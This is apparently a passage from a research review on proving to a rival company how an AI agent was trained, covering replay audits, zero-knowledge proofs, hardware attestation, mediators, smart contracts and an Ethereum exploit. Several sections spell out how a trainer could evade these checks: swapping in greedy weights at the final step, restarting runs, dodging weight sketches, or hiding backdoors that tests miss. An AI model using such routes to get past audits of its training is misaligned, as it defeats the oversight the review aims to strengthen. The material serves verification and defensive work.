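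Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a proof at the start of a run that the computer carried out the declared procedure, but they acknowledge that this proof doesn't show what the model will learn. Donaghy and colleagues say that a full audit doesn't remove a model's biases, although an auditor can learn from it which ones to expect.

B can learn more by testing the finished agent, and here a test against a single defecting partner would distinguish the two policies. But B can run only the tests it thinks of, and some situations, such as an unusually high-stakes negotiation, may be hard to imitate. This is most a problem for claims about the reward, because B wants to know that A's agent will take B's interests into account everywhere, and training with w = 1 supports that conclusion only for situations similar to those in which the agent learned.

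## How far can a training run be proved to a rival?

A company that trained an agent might prove that its computer carried out the declared training steps, that the finished agent gets a certain score on a test, or that a particular model issued the rewards. A rival has to know which of these the company has proved. Even with a perfect proof that A's computer updated the weights correctly, B can't tell whether the reward included B's payoff unless the proof also covers how the computer calculated the reward.

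### Replaying part of the run

In replay, an auditor repeats some of the training steps and compares the results with the trainer's record. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues, requires saving copies of the model's weights frequently, which Liu and Sharma consider impractical for large models. Choi and colleagues added checks on the training data in 2023. Different types of GPU round numbers differently, so in 2024 Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer record its rounding decisions for an auditor with other hardware to copy.

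That auditor still has to repeat the training. Refereed delegation instead gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and repeats only that step. Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so about 15 comparisons are enough for a run of 18,000 steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that only one of the providers has to be honest. But every provider needs the training data and the reward, which a principal may not want to show to anyone.

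Liu and Sharma's own method, Training Witnesses (September 2026), moves the replay onto the trainer's computer. The same hardware then runs each step both times, so the rounding matches. The procedure works like this:

1. Before training, the software saves a compiled copy of the update program, which takes the current weights and a batch of data and returns new weights. It records a digest of this program and measures its size, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside the code.
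2. At each step, the software records a short sketch of the weights, a digest of the batch, and a digest of the learning rule's internal state (such as running averages of past gradients).
3. After the step, it records the new weights and internal state in the same way.
4. A random number computed from these records decides whether to replay the step. The trainer can't predict it, because the computation uses a secret key that the trainer never sees.
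5. If the number selects the step, the software runs the saved program again on the same inputs and compares the results.
6. The software signs the record, links it to the previous one and moves on to a new signing key. Any later change to an old record would break the chain.

The checker receives the starting weights, the final weights and the chain of records. It confirms that the chain is intact and that the final weights match a record in it. This check runs on an ordinary processor and requires no retraining. The checker can also look up whether a particular text was in the training data. This can partly prove that training left something out, but only for texts the checker can name and only within the recorded run.

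The sketch makes it practical to record every step. For example, a sketch might record only half the sum of a row of four weights. If a trainer secretly raises one weight by 0.2, the recorded number changes by 0.1. To hide this, the trainer must alter at least one other weight. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, a change that leaves all l numbers the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. In training a language model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, with 1% of steps replayed, Liu and Sharma's software took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

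### The odds of catching a false step

Suppose the software replays each step with probability p and the trainer falsifies k steps. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance that all k escape is

(1 − p)ᵏ

which gives these results:

| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step escapes | 50 false steps all escape | 300 false steps all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 61% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% | almost never |
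| 50% | 50% | almost never | almost never |

Liu and Sharma detected harmful amounts of altered training data almost every time while replaying only 1% of steps, but they spread the alterations evenly over the run, so many steps were false. A company that wants to make its agent greedy may need far fewer false steps. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a larger one, and the small model began to exploit the larger one after about fifty steps. If a longer run contained fifty false steps, replaying 1% of the run would miss all of them more often than not.

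A could cheat with a single false step. It could train a greedy agent separately and, in the last step of the recorded run, replace the cooperative agent's weights with the greedy ones. The formula gives this swap a 99% chance of escaping detection. B could reduce the danger by insisting on a replay of the last step and of any step in which the weights moved unusually far. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so B might also ask for a replay of every step, which would roughly double the computation required.

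The assumption that a replay always exposes a false step holds for ordinary tampering with data. Different data produce different gradients, which change the learning rule's internal state, and the replay compares that state in full. But a trainer could leave the internal state correct and change only the weights, in a way that the sketch misses. The replay would then compare only one weight, chosen at random. If the change touched 10% of the weights, a replay would expose it one time in ten. If 1% of steps were replayed, 300 such steps would all go undetected 74% of the time. This is hard to do in practice. When Liu and Sharma optimised a small model's weights to avoid the sketch, the sketch detected every attempt they report, apparently because small rounding errors made the change detectable.

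A trainer could also quietly restart until a run with false steps escapes detection. If 300 false steps go undetected 5% of the time, this would take about twenty runs on average. The method therefore gives each run a single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. B should issue that number itself and keep count.

All these odds depend on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine. It holds the secret keys, makes the random choices and signs the records, so a trainer who extracted the keys could sign a false chain. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code. They call their protection of the surrounding Python software "best-effort" and did not commission a full security audit. They gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed. This is weak evidence, because a company with a large deal at stake could spend much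 longer trying. Their design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of the scrambled program, but they did not use one in their tests because of the overhead.

The method works better for claims about the learning rule and the data than for claims about the reward. If the update program calculates the reward, as it could for a known payoff table, replay checks the reward too. If the rewards come from outside the program, they are recorded as data, and the checker learns only which numbers the trainer used. B also needs a copy of A's final weights to check them, which would let B practise against A's agent.

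### Proving the updates without showing them

A zero-knowledge proof could remove that last problem, because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A would first publish cryptographic commitments to its data and starting weights. These are short digests that fix the contents without revealing them. A would then prove that running the declared calculation on the committed data and starting weights gives weights that match another digest.

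Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Freivalds' algorithm, a simple test, shows why. Suppose A claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, X and Y, gives a third table, Z. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. B can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare X(Yr) with Zr, which takes three million. If Z is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, which also work when B can't see the tables. For operations other than adding and multiplying, the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

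These tests need exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that Freivalds' algorithm would reject correct results from a GPU, because rounding makes X(Yr) differ slightly from Zr. Most systems therefore convert the model's numbers to whole numbers and prove that version of the calculation. It differs slightly from the calculation a GPU would normally perform, so the prover has to treat the whole-number version as the real training run.

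Researchers have measured the resources needed to prove a training step in several systems. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves steps of ordinary training for an image-recognition network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources Kaizen needs alongside those for other systems. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 as *VeriLoRA*, applies the idea to language models. It proves LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also uses LoRA and combines the proofs for all the steps into one.

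| System | Model | Proving one step | Cryptographic commitments | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 882 s | 218 s | 0.13 s |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s | 156–554 s | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, 2,048 tokens per step | 17–31 s | not listed separately | under 0.2 s for the final proof |

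The systems use different hardware and settings, so the table compares them only roughly. Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running the step.

A thousandfold overhead may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run. With the smallest VeriLoRA model, proving a step and making its cryptographic commitments takes 278 seconds, so fifty steps would take just under four hours. That is with one training example per step. With 64, the same run would take about ten days if the time grows in proportion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports speeds at which proving fifty steps would take between 14 and 26 minutes. A company could also prove the steps after training and divide the work among several machines.

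Two rivals can avoid proving the much larger pre-training run by starting from the same openly published model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes this approach, with a proof that the released model came from public starting weights through a declared training program and a dataset fixed by a cryptographic commitment. The proof can also enforce limits on how much data comes from each source. If the two sides agreed on a dataset of cooperative decisions, such as the one the experimenters used to fine-tune GPT-4o, the proof would come close to giving B the assurance it needs. B would know the data, the learning rule and the starting point, and could use a digest to check whether the same weights were playing.

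An agent that keeps learning during play needs a new proof after every update. At 278 seconds per proof, a 3-billion-parameter agent could make about 13 proven updates an hour, which might be enough for a slow negotiation but not for fast trading. A learning rule such as LOLA also needs the opponent's exact parameters, so B would have to show A its current parameters instead of keeping them secret, and the proof would only confirm that they were the real ones.

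### A plan for the largest models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan for proving the pre-training of frontier models. The trainer would record digests throughout the run and prove only what an auditor later asked about, rather than every step.

The trainer would first publish a digest of the model's architecture, dataset and starting weights. The auditor would then choose random training examples, and the trainer would prove that one full step on those examples followed the declared procedure. During the rest of the run, the trainer's GPUs would publish digests of six intermediate results in each layer at every step. A device on the network cables would independently record the data passing between machines. The auditor could then pick a step and some numbers within it, and the trainer would have to prove those numbers correct. Unlike the systems above, this one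 would check the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed.

The odds of detection work as they do for replay. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, 4,605 random checks have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all. If only one number in a million is wrong, the same checks will miss it more than 99% of the time.

So far the researchers have measured only the slowdown from making every operation repeat exactly. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, it was 1.6% with short sequences and 8.2% with long ones. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate a total slowdown of 2% to 10%, and about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs to prove one complete step. They also estimate that a mixture of many small checks and a few complete ones would add about $326,000 to that model's training budget of $100 million. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months.

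That schedule depends on thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the gradients, for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. A fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force the researchers to redesign the protocol.

The plan's network device can't record data that moves between GPUs inside one machine, so it records nothing if a company fine-tunes its agent on a single machine. The plan also does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

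### Proving how the finished agent behaves

Sometimes B only cares what A's agent will do. zkLLMPoT, a system built by Liang and colleagues, proves a statement about the finished model, not the training steps. The auditor first chooses a way of scoring the model and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. Finally, the trainer proves what score the committed weights get on those texts.

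For example, B could write fifty situations resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma and score A's agent by the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the agent gives the cooperative answer. An agent that cooperates with 95% probability in every situation scores about 0.05, while one that cooperates with 10% probability scores about 2.3. B might accept any score below 0.1. B would learn the score but not the weights or the reward.

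Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They added up these times from separate measurements of the model's main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof of a real test may take longer. For the smaller models, the trainer also needs 138 to 206 seconds to make the cryptographic commitment, but can reuse it for later tests. At these speeds, proving fifty situations of 512 tokens each would take 34 to 49 minutes for the smaller models.

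The amount of work zkLLMPoT takes doesn't depend on how long the training lasted or what kind it was. An agent that learned by reinforcement learning against dozens of partners is no harder to test than one that learned from a fixed dataset. Of these proofs, zkLLMPoT therefore takes the least work to apply to the agents that rivals would actually use.

However, the proof covers only the texts that B wrote. The cryptographic commitment stops A from answering the tests with a different model, but the model may still have a backdoor that B's tests don't trigger. Each proof also covers a fixed text, so B would have to write out a negotiation up to some point and ask what the agent would do next. B also learns something about the agent from every score, and after enough tests may learn where it will concede, so A has a reason to limit the number of tests.

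B also needs to know that the model it tested is the one that plays. Systems that prove individual outputs can show this using the same kind of digest. Xia and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. They also list a much faster system from the vendor Attestable, at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. If it runs that fast in general use, an agent could attach a proof to each message without delaying a negotiation. For an agent that no longer learns, a digest of its weights, a good score on B's tests and a proof with every move might give B most of what it needs, without a proof of training.

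### Proving where a reward came from

A real negotiation has no table of B's payoffs, so A may judge how good a deal is for B with a reward model, a separate neural network that scores the agent's answers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to prove that a score came from a particular reward model.

In VRMaaS, the service that runs the reward model publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. For each request, it returns a score and a proof that ties the score to those weights, the request and the numerical settings. Without these ties, a valid proof could be reused where it doesn't apply. Liao, Xi and colleagues built a simpler system that proved only the calculation, and it accepted six kinds of substitution, including an old score reused for a new request. At each of three model sizes, VRMaaS rejected all 13 kinds of attack they tried.

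Producing a score with its proof took from 50 seconds, for a 1-billion-parameter model and a 256-token text, to 206 seconds, for an 8-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text. Checking took two to five seconds. A fifty-step fine-tuning run with 64 scored answers per step needs 3,200 scores, so proving all of them would take about 44 hours with the smaller model and more than seven days with the larger one. B could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, with the same odds as for replay.

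The proof covers a whole-number version of the reward model, which ranked pairs of answers the same way as the ordinary version in 93.5% to 99% of cases, with the lowest agreement on long texts. A would therefore have to train on the whole-number version's scores, or the proofs would cover slightly different rewards from the ones A used.

The VRMaaS proof also starts only after the software has turned the text into numbers, so it doesn't show that those numbers represent the conversation A claims to have scored. Nor does it cover what A does with the scores. A could collect a complete set of valid scores that count B's welfare and then train its agent on A's own profit instead. To rule this out, A would need to prove that it computed its training updates from those same scores. B also has to judge for itself whether the reward model values B's interests correctly, perhaps by choosing or supplying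 the model.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

Hardware attestation relies on processors that can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a digest of the program it has loaded and signs a statement containing that digest with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. B checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the digest with that of the training program it agreed to.

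The program runs at close to normal speed inside the protected area, so A could put the whole training process there, including the game, reward, learning rule and training partners. At the end, the chip would sign a digest of the final weights. This is the only method here that could cover a complete reinforcement-learning run today without making it much more expensive.

In return, B has to trust more, including what Xia and colleagues name: the hardware vendor and the implementation of the protected area. An attacker who extracts a chip's key can sign statements about training that never happened, and A, which has the most to gain from an attack, keeps the machine in its own building. B or someone it trusts also has to read the code to check that the agreed program does what A says. The chip signs for whatever data it receives, including a false figure for A's production costs.

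Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few firms make suitable chips, which they see as a liability for agreements between states. They think new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Two companies may find it easier than two governments to trust a manufacturer that neither controls. The objection would still apply if one of the companies made the chips or was one of the manufacturer's largest customers.

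### Training against other learning agents

Nobody appears to have published a cryptographic proof of a reinforcement-learning run with several agents, although most methods of cooperation use this kind of training. A proof looks feasible for agents as small as those in Foerster and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each policy consists of five probabilities. Liang and colleagues reran a 2023 system that proves the training of a model with about a thousand parameters, and it took ten minutes, plus about an hour for the cryptographic commitments. Someone would still have to build a system that handles games.

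Such a proof would have to cover both how the agents produced their data and how they learned from it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a way to do this for a single model. Once the trainer has fixed the policy and the random seeds, only one set of outputs is possible, so the trainer can prove that the recorded outputs are the right ones. With two agents, the proof would have to cover both policies' outputs in every round, the payoffs under the game's rules, the reward calculated from those payoffs, and the resulting update. If the partner is also learning, its updates would need proof too.

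Rivals A and B, who train their agents against each other, could divide the work of proving their training runs. B knows what its own agent did and can sign each of its moves. A would then have to prove only that its agent chose its replies according to the declared policy, that the payoffs followed the agreed rules, and that its update used those payoffs. B would prove the same about its own agent's training. Neither would have to show the other its weights unless the learning rule required them.

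Proving time is still a serious obstacle for large language models. At zkLLM's speed, proving one agent's side of the conversations in a single training step that used 64 of them would take about 16 hours, and proving the update would take additional time. A principal that wants to prove such a run now would have to use hardware attestation or replay.

The table shows what each method could establish about A's agent if A used it correctly:

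| Method | Reward | Learning rule | Data | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Only if the recorded program calculates it | Yes, with the odds above | Yes, with the same odds | Identifies the weights |
| Kaizen, VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Only if the proof includes its calculation | Yes, for every proven step | Shows that training used the declared data | Identifies the weights by a digest |
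| June 2026 plan (not yet built) | Not yet | Yes, for sampled steps of pre-training | Yes, for sampled steps | Identifies the weights by a digest |
| zkLLMPoT | No | No | At most a hint that the model memorised a text | Score on tests that B chooses |
| VRMaaS | Shows which model gave a score, but not that A trained on it | No | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if calculated in the protected area | Yes | Shows what A entered, but not that it is true | Identifies the weights by a digest |

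## Who could vouch for a training process?

The proofs in the previous section take time, and most cover only part of a training run. Two rivals might instead turn to a mediator, a third party such as an auditing firm that examines one side's training records in private and tells the other what it found. Sun and colleagues argue that the rivals then have to trust the mediator, which may be no more trustworthy than they are, and propose commitments on blockchains as a remedy.

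### How the mediator becomes the weak point

Their argument has five steps:

1. Some methods of cooperation need facts about the rival's training, such as its reward or its agent's current parameters.
2. Principals don't want to show these facts to a competitor, so they show them to a mediator, who reports to the other side.
3. The other side can't check the report. If the game has several equilibria, the mediator can in effect choose one by what it reports.
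4. A principal can therefore gain by bribing the mediator to misreport. The mediator risks nothing, because no single agent can prove that it cheated.
5. Principals who foresee this stop relying on the mediator. Their agents try to model the opponent from its behaviour instead, and lose some of the gains from cooperation.

The loss in the last step does occur with LOLA, which works less reliably when agents have to estimate each other's parameters, but the loss may be smaller for later methods.

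In some games, the mediator does risk something. Suppose B bribes the mediator to certify a greedy agent as one trained with w = 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B gains from any bribe worth less than one point per round, but A sees the defection after one round. A still can't easily prove fraud, because B can blame a failed training run.

A mediator might worry about its reputation, but Sun and colleagues cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a reminder that this may not be enough to keep it honest. They also doubt that identity checks would prevent collusion, because one party can run many software agents under different names.

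Mediators can also steer agents openly, by paying them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies a mediator who knows only the game and an upper bound on each agent's regret. If total payments are capped at a fixed amount, the mediator can't always steer the agents to the equilibrium it wants. A mediator may not need to pay agents who believe its reports.

### The stop-light game

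Sun and colleagues illustrate the mediator's power with two cars at a crossing. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column goes Fast | Column uses Caution | Column Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row goes Fast** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 7, 2 |
| **Row uses Caution** | 1, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 | 6, 2 |
| **Row Stops** | 2, 7 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

A mediator draws a random signal that both players see. Each signal has two letters, and the column player's instruction comes first, so FS tells Column to go Fast and Row to Stop. If both obey, they get the following:

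| Signal | Probability | Column's payoff | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS | 1/3 | 7 | 2 |
| SF | 1/3 | 2 | 7 |
| CS | 1/6 | 6 | 2 |
| SC | 1/6 | 2 | 6 |

Each player averages (7 + 2)/3 + (6 + 2)/6 ≈ 4.33. If Column ignored the signals and always went Fast while Row obeyed, Column would average 7/3 + 0/3 + 7/6 + 3/6 = 4. Always using Caution would give Column about 3.68, and always Stopping would give 3.

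The signals therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can do better on average by always playing one fixed action while the others follow their signals. The same comparison defines regret, so the joint play of no-regret agents approaches such an equilibrium over time.

But the definition assumes that players can't change their minds after seeing a signal. After CS, Column expects Row to Stop and can get 7 instead of 6 by going Fast. Row expects Caution from Column and can get 3 instead of 2 by going Fast. If both go Fast, both get 0.

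One solution would be for each principal to promise not to use a learning rule that minimises swap regret, since an agent trained that way would learn to replace Caution with Fast. Sun and colleagues object that a principal has no reason to keep this promise if the forbidden rule earns more.

A deposit works better. Suppose each player hands over d points and loses them if they disobey. After CS, Column gets 7 − d by going Fast and 6 by obeying, while Row gets 3 − d by going Fast and 2 by obeying. If d is above 1, both prefer to obey. After FS or SF, neither gains by disobeying, even without a deposit.

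However, the deposit enforces whatever the mediator recommends, good or bad. If the player told to use Caution always went Fast and the other still Stopped, each would average 4.5, more than they get by obeying.

The deposit also doesn't stop bribery. Column gets 7 whenever the signal is FS, so it would pay up to 2.67 points for a guaranteed FS, and Row would be left with 2. Row can't object to a single FS, because an honest mediator sends it a third of the time. Ten in a row would be more suspicious, since an honest mediator has a 1 in 59,049 chance of sending that. A mediator that only raised the frequency of FS from a third to a half would take much longer to expose.

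False reports about training can be even harder to expose. Suppose the mediator tells Row that Column's agent always goes Fast and can no longer learn. Row's best reply is to Stop. Column's agent then goes Fast even if it is still learning, because Fast is its best reply to Stop, so everything Row sees fits the report. Row would have to go Fast to test the report, and would risk getting 0 until Column's agent adapted.

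### Why cheating can be impossible to show

The claim that no single agent can prove the mediator cheated comes from auction theory. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who promises to follow certain rules but speaks to each bidder in private. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $60. The auctioneer can charge the winner $99 instead of $60. The winner can't prove it was cheated, because it sees only its own bid and the price, and another bidder could have bid $99.

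Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation of this kind. An auction is credible if the auctioneer never gains from a safe departure.

A mediator who passes on facts about training could misreport them, because each side sees only its own half of the exchange. A middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission has the same opportunity. If the seller asks $100, the middleman can quote the buyer $120 and keep the difference.

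Changing the procedure can sometimes keep the auctioneer honest. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by inventing other bids. In an ascending auction, an invented bid risks making the last real bidder quit. But these fixes have limits. Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' private values are independent draws from the same distribution. They prove that no such auction can at once be credible, let everyone bid just once, and make honest bidding the best strategy whatever others do.

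If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the problem would disappear. A mediator of training could likewise publish its reports, so that it couldn't tell different parties different things, but this would help less than in an auction. An auctioneer deceives the winner without help from the other bidders, who could expose the fraud by telling the winner what they bid. When B bribes the mediator to lie about B's training, B has the true record but no reason to show it to A.

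### Replacing the mediator with a contract

Sun and colleagues instead propose a decentralised commitment device, which enforces a commitment without relying on any single mediator. Their main example is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues explain that many computers run a blockchain and must agree on its contents. A well-designed blockchain makes it very hard for any single party to stop the program or alter its results.

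In the stop-light game, both players could send their deposits to a smart contract that returns a player's deposit only if that player obeys the signal. The contract could also draw the signal, so Column would have no mediator to bribe for FS. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) notes that smart contracts can get random numbers from a public source called a randomness beacon.

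A device of this kind can protect a commitment by requiring a cryptographic proof before it accepts an action, or by accepting the action and penalising the party later if someone shows a breach. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proving the output of a model as small as GPT-2 took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model, and that most deployed systems relied on penalties.

Like the fines in the two-firm market, the deposit D has to exceed the gain from a breach divided by the chance of losing the deposit. A deposit large enough to deter breaches on ordinary days may be far too small on the rare day when the gain is enormous. Sun and colleagues call this the main weakness of relying on penalties.

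### Those who order the transactions

Blockchains have mediators too. On Ethereum, the blockchain that many smart contracts use, computers called validators take turns proposing the next block of transactions. Whoever assembles a block can see the waiting transactions and decide which to include and in what order. The profit available from these choices is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

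Suppose a token costs $100 and a trader's waiting order allows a price of up to $110. In what traders call a sandwich, a bot that sees the order can buy tokens first to push the price up, let the trader buy at nearly $110, and then sell.

AI agents that made commitments through smart contracts would face the same danger. Anyone who could see an agent's conditional offer before it took effect could simulate the outcome repeatedly, then insert their own move just before or after the offer. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete to commit first, as a Stackelberg leader does, perhaps by flooding the network to stop the others' commitments from reaching the mediator.

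Smart contracts can make bribery easier. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* describes a vendor who profits by committing to a scheme and promising small payments to later vendors who go along with it. If there are too many vendors to pay, the contract can pick one at random to receive the bribe. A principal could use a similar contract to promise to pay a mediator for a false certificate, and the mediator wouldn't have to trust the principal to pay.

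### A broken commitment worth $20 million

In April 2023, a validator broke a commitment on Ethereum and took about $20 million from trading bots. Flashbots' *Post mortem* explains how it happened. Flashbots maintained the software involved, and two members of Sun's team worked there.

The software let validators sell the right to fill their blocks to specialists called builders. A validator that saw a builder's block too early could copy its profitable trades, so a trusted third party called a relay held the block. The validator signed the block's header, a short summary that committed the validator to the block without revealing the contents. The relay then published the full block.

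The attacker registered a validator and placed trades designed to attract sandwich bots. Several bots responded, and a builder put their trades into a block. When the attacker's turn came, it signed a header with false entries. The relay checked the signature but not whether the header was valid. The network rejected the block, but the relay still showed the attacker its contents. The attacker then built a different block that split up the bots' trades and took their money.

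According to Sigma Prime's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC*, the penalty for signing two conflicting blocks is usually about 1 ETH, which was worth less than $2,000 at the time. Even if the attacker was certain to pay this penalty, they earned about ten thousand times as much from the breach.

Developers fixed the software within hours, but D'Amato and Neuder (2023), in *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS*, found that a harder version of the attack remained possible. A validator could sign a valid header, wait for the relay to publish the block, and quickly send out a conflicting block. The attack would succeed if enough other validators voted for the second block in time. One proposed defence would have validators lock onto the first header before anyone saw the block's contents. D'Amato and Neuder thought this probably wouldn't fit within the network's four-second voting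 deadline.

The law didn't provide the missing penalty either. In November 2026, a US judge acquitted two brothers charged over the exploit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The judge found no evidence of a material misrepresentation and noted that the trades didn't take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

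Rivals who exchange secrets about their agents could run into the same trouble. If A commits to its training and B then reveals its agent's parameters, B needs to know before doing so that A's commitment is valid and that A would lose more by breaking it than those parameters are worth.

### What a contract can check about training

Suppose A deposits money in a smart contract that will pay B if A didn't train its agent with w = 1. The contract can hold the money and apply the rule, but it can't observe A's training. It needs either a proof it can check or a report from outside.

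A zero-knowledge proof would suit a smart contract because checking one takes little computation. The contract could also accept a signed statement from protected hardware. Either way, the limits described in the previous section would still apply.

In blockchain systems, an oracle is the component that brings in outside information. Allen and colleagues stress that an oracle can show which source data came from, but not that the data are correct. If an auditing firm reports that A used w = 1, the contract can confirm that the firm sent the report. But A can bribe the firm, so the rivals still have to trust a mediator.

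*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests using an AI judge as the oracle for contracts that require assessing complex work. The judge would receive the work and the contract's terms and return a pass or a fail. Rivals would want to know who trained the judge and on what data.

Blockchains also don't keep data confidential by default, so A could publish a digest of its training record instead of the record itself. This would stop A from altering the record later, but it wouldn't show whether the record was true in the first place.

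A smart contract can therefore replace a mediator who holds deposits, applies rules or draws random signals, but not one who finds out how a principal trained its agent. Sun and colleagues recognise a related limit, which is that the inputs to a commitment may be false. In their stop-light game, for instance, an owner might modify a car to read CS as FS.

### What researchers have built since 2023

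Sun and colleagues ended their paper by calling on others to implement cooperative AI methods on decentralised commitment devices. Three years later, no published system appears to use a smart contract to enforce a claim about how someone trained a learning agent. Allen and colleagues conclude more generally that meaningful integration of AI and blockchain technology is still at a very early stage.

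Policy proposals are more advanced than implementations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends controls that include smart contracts and claims that an agent can certify without revealing the details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also discusses smart contracts as commitment devices, but warns that users may get around a commitment. For example, if the commitment depends on changing an agent's weights so that the agent takes some action, the user could shut the agent down. The paper leaves open whether private companies will provide enough of these devices.

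Existing systems mostly concern what agents do rather than how they were trained. The smart contract in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) registers agents with descriptive data and logs their behaviour. An owner could include a description of the agent's training, but registering it wouldn't prove it accurate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) study commitments that agents make within a game.

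The closest working system relies on penalties. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, let a company back promises about its agent with a deposit. For example, it might promise that an email assistant will write only to people on an approved list. The process works as follows:

1. The company puts the deposit and a digest of the rule on a blockchain.
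2. While the agent works, software records each action it takes through an outside tool, such as sending an email. After each entry, the software sends the user a signed digest of the record so far, so the company can't change it later without being caught.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and puts up a smaller sum, which goes to the company if the challenge fails.
4. The company has three days to give the full record to a verifier, who checks it against the digests and applies the rule.
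5. If the verifier finds a breach, the contract pays the user automatically. It also pays if the company withholds the record or supplies one that doesn't match.

Hua and colleagues ran the system on a public blockchain and tested its rules on three sets of recorded agent tasks. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions more explicitly. Its false alarm rates were 6.7% and 7.4%, respectively.

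With a 63.6% chance of detection, the deposit, D, has to exceed 1.57 times the gain from a breach. If users challenged every run and each false alarm cost an honest company its whole deposit, the company would lose on average about a tenth of that gain per run. A dishonest company could choose breaches that the record doesn't reveal, which would lower the rate of detection.

The system still needs a mediator. Hua and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest and that the company installs the recording software correctly. They suggest cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the verifier, but they haven't built that version.

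*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes the other approach and requires proof in advance. The agent runs inside a protected program called the Airlock, and must prove that each action respects an agreed contract before the Airlock carries it out. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent has to keep the cost of a family's trip within 2,000 euros, and the Airlock holds the agency's fee until the agent proves that it has finished the job. Both parties check the Airlock's software through hardware attestation. If a term requires judgement, such as how good a hotel is, they agree beforehand on an AI model and a prompt, and accept the model's verdict as true. Because the guarantees are meant to hold for any agent, the Airlock never examines how the agent was trained.

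One of Hua and colleagues' rules would be useful for claims about training. A principal could publish a digest of its training record and leave a deposit, which it would lose if it refused to open the record to a verifier when challenged. An honest principal would lose as much by refusing as a dishonest one, so it would have good reason to cooperate. The verifier would still have to replay enough of the run to catch a false record, and the rivals would have to choose a verifier that neither could bribe.

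## Can agents cooperate without proof of each other's training?

Proofs cover only parts of a training run, and a mediator may lie. A principal could instead have its agent judge the rival's agent by how it plays. Sun and colleagues expect agents that do this to lose some of the gains from cooperation. In simple games the loss can be small, but a rival may still do better by training its agent differently.

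Researchers have tried two approaches. In the first, an agent tests whether its counterpart is learning to cooperate and punishes it if not. In the second, an agent is trained against many kinds of opponents, so that it learns to work out during play which kind it is facing.

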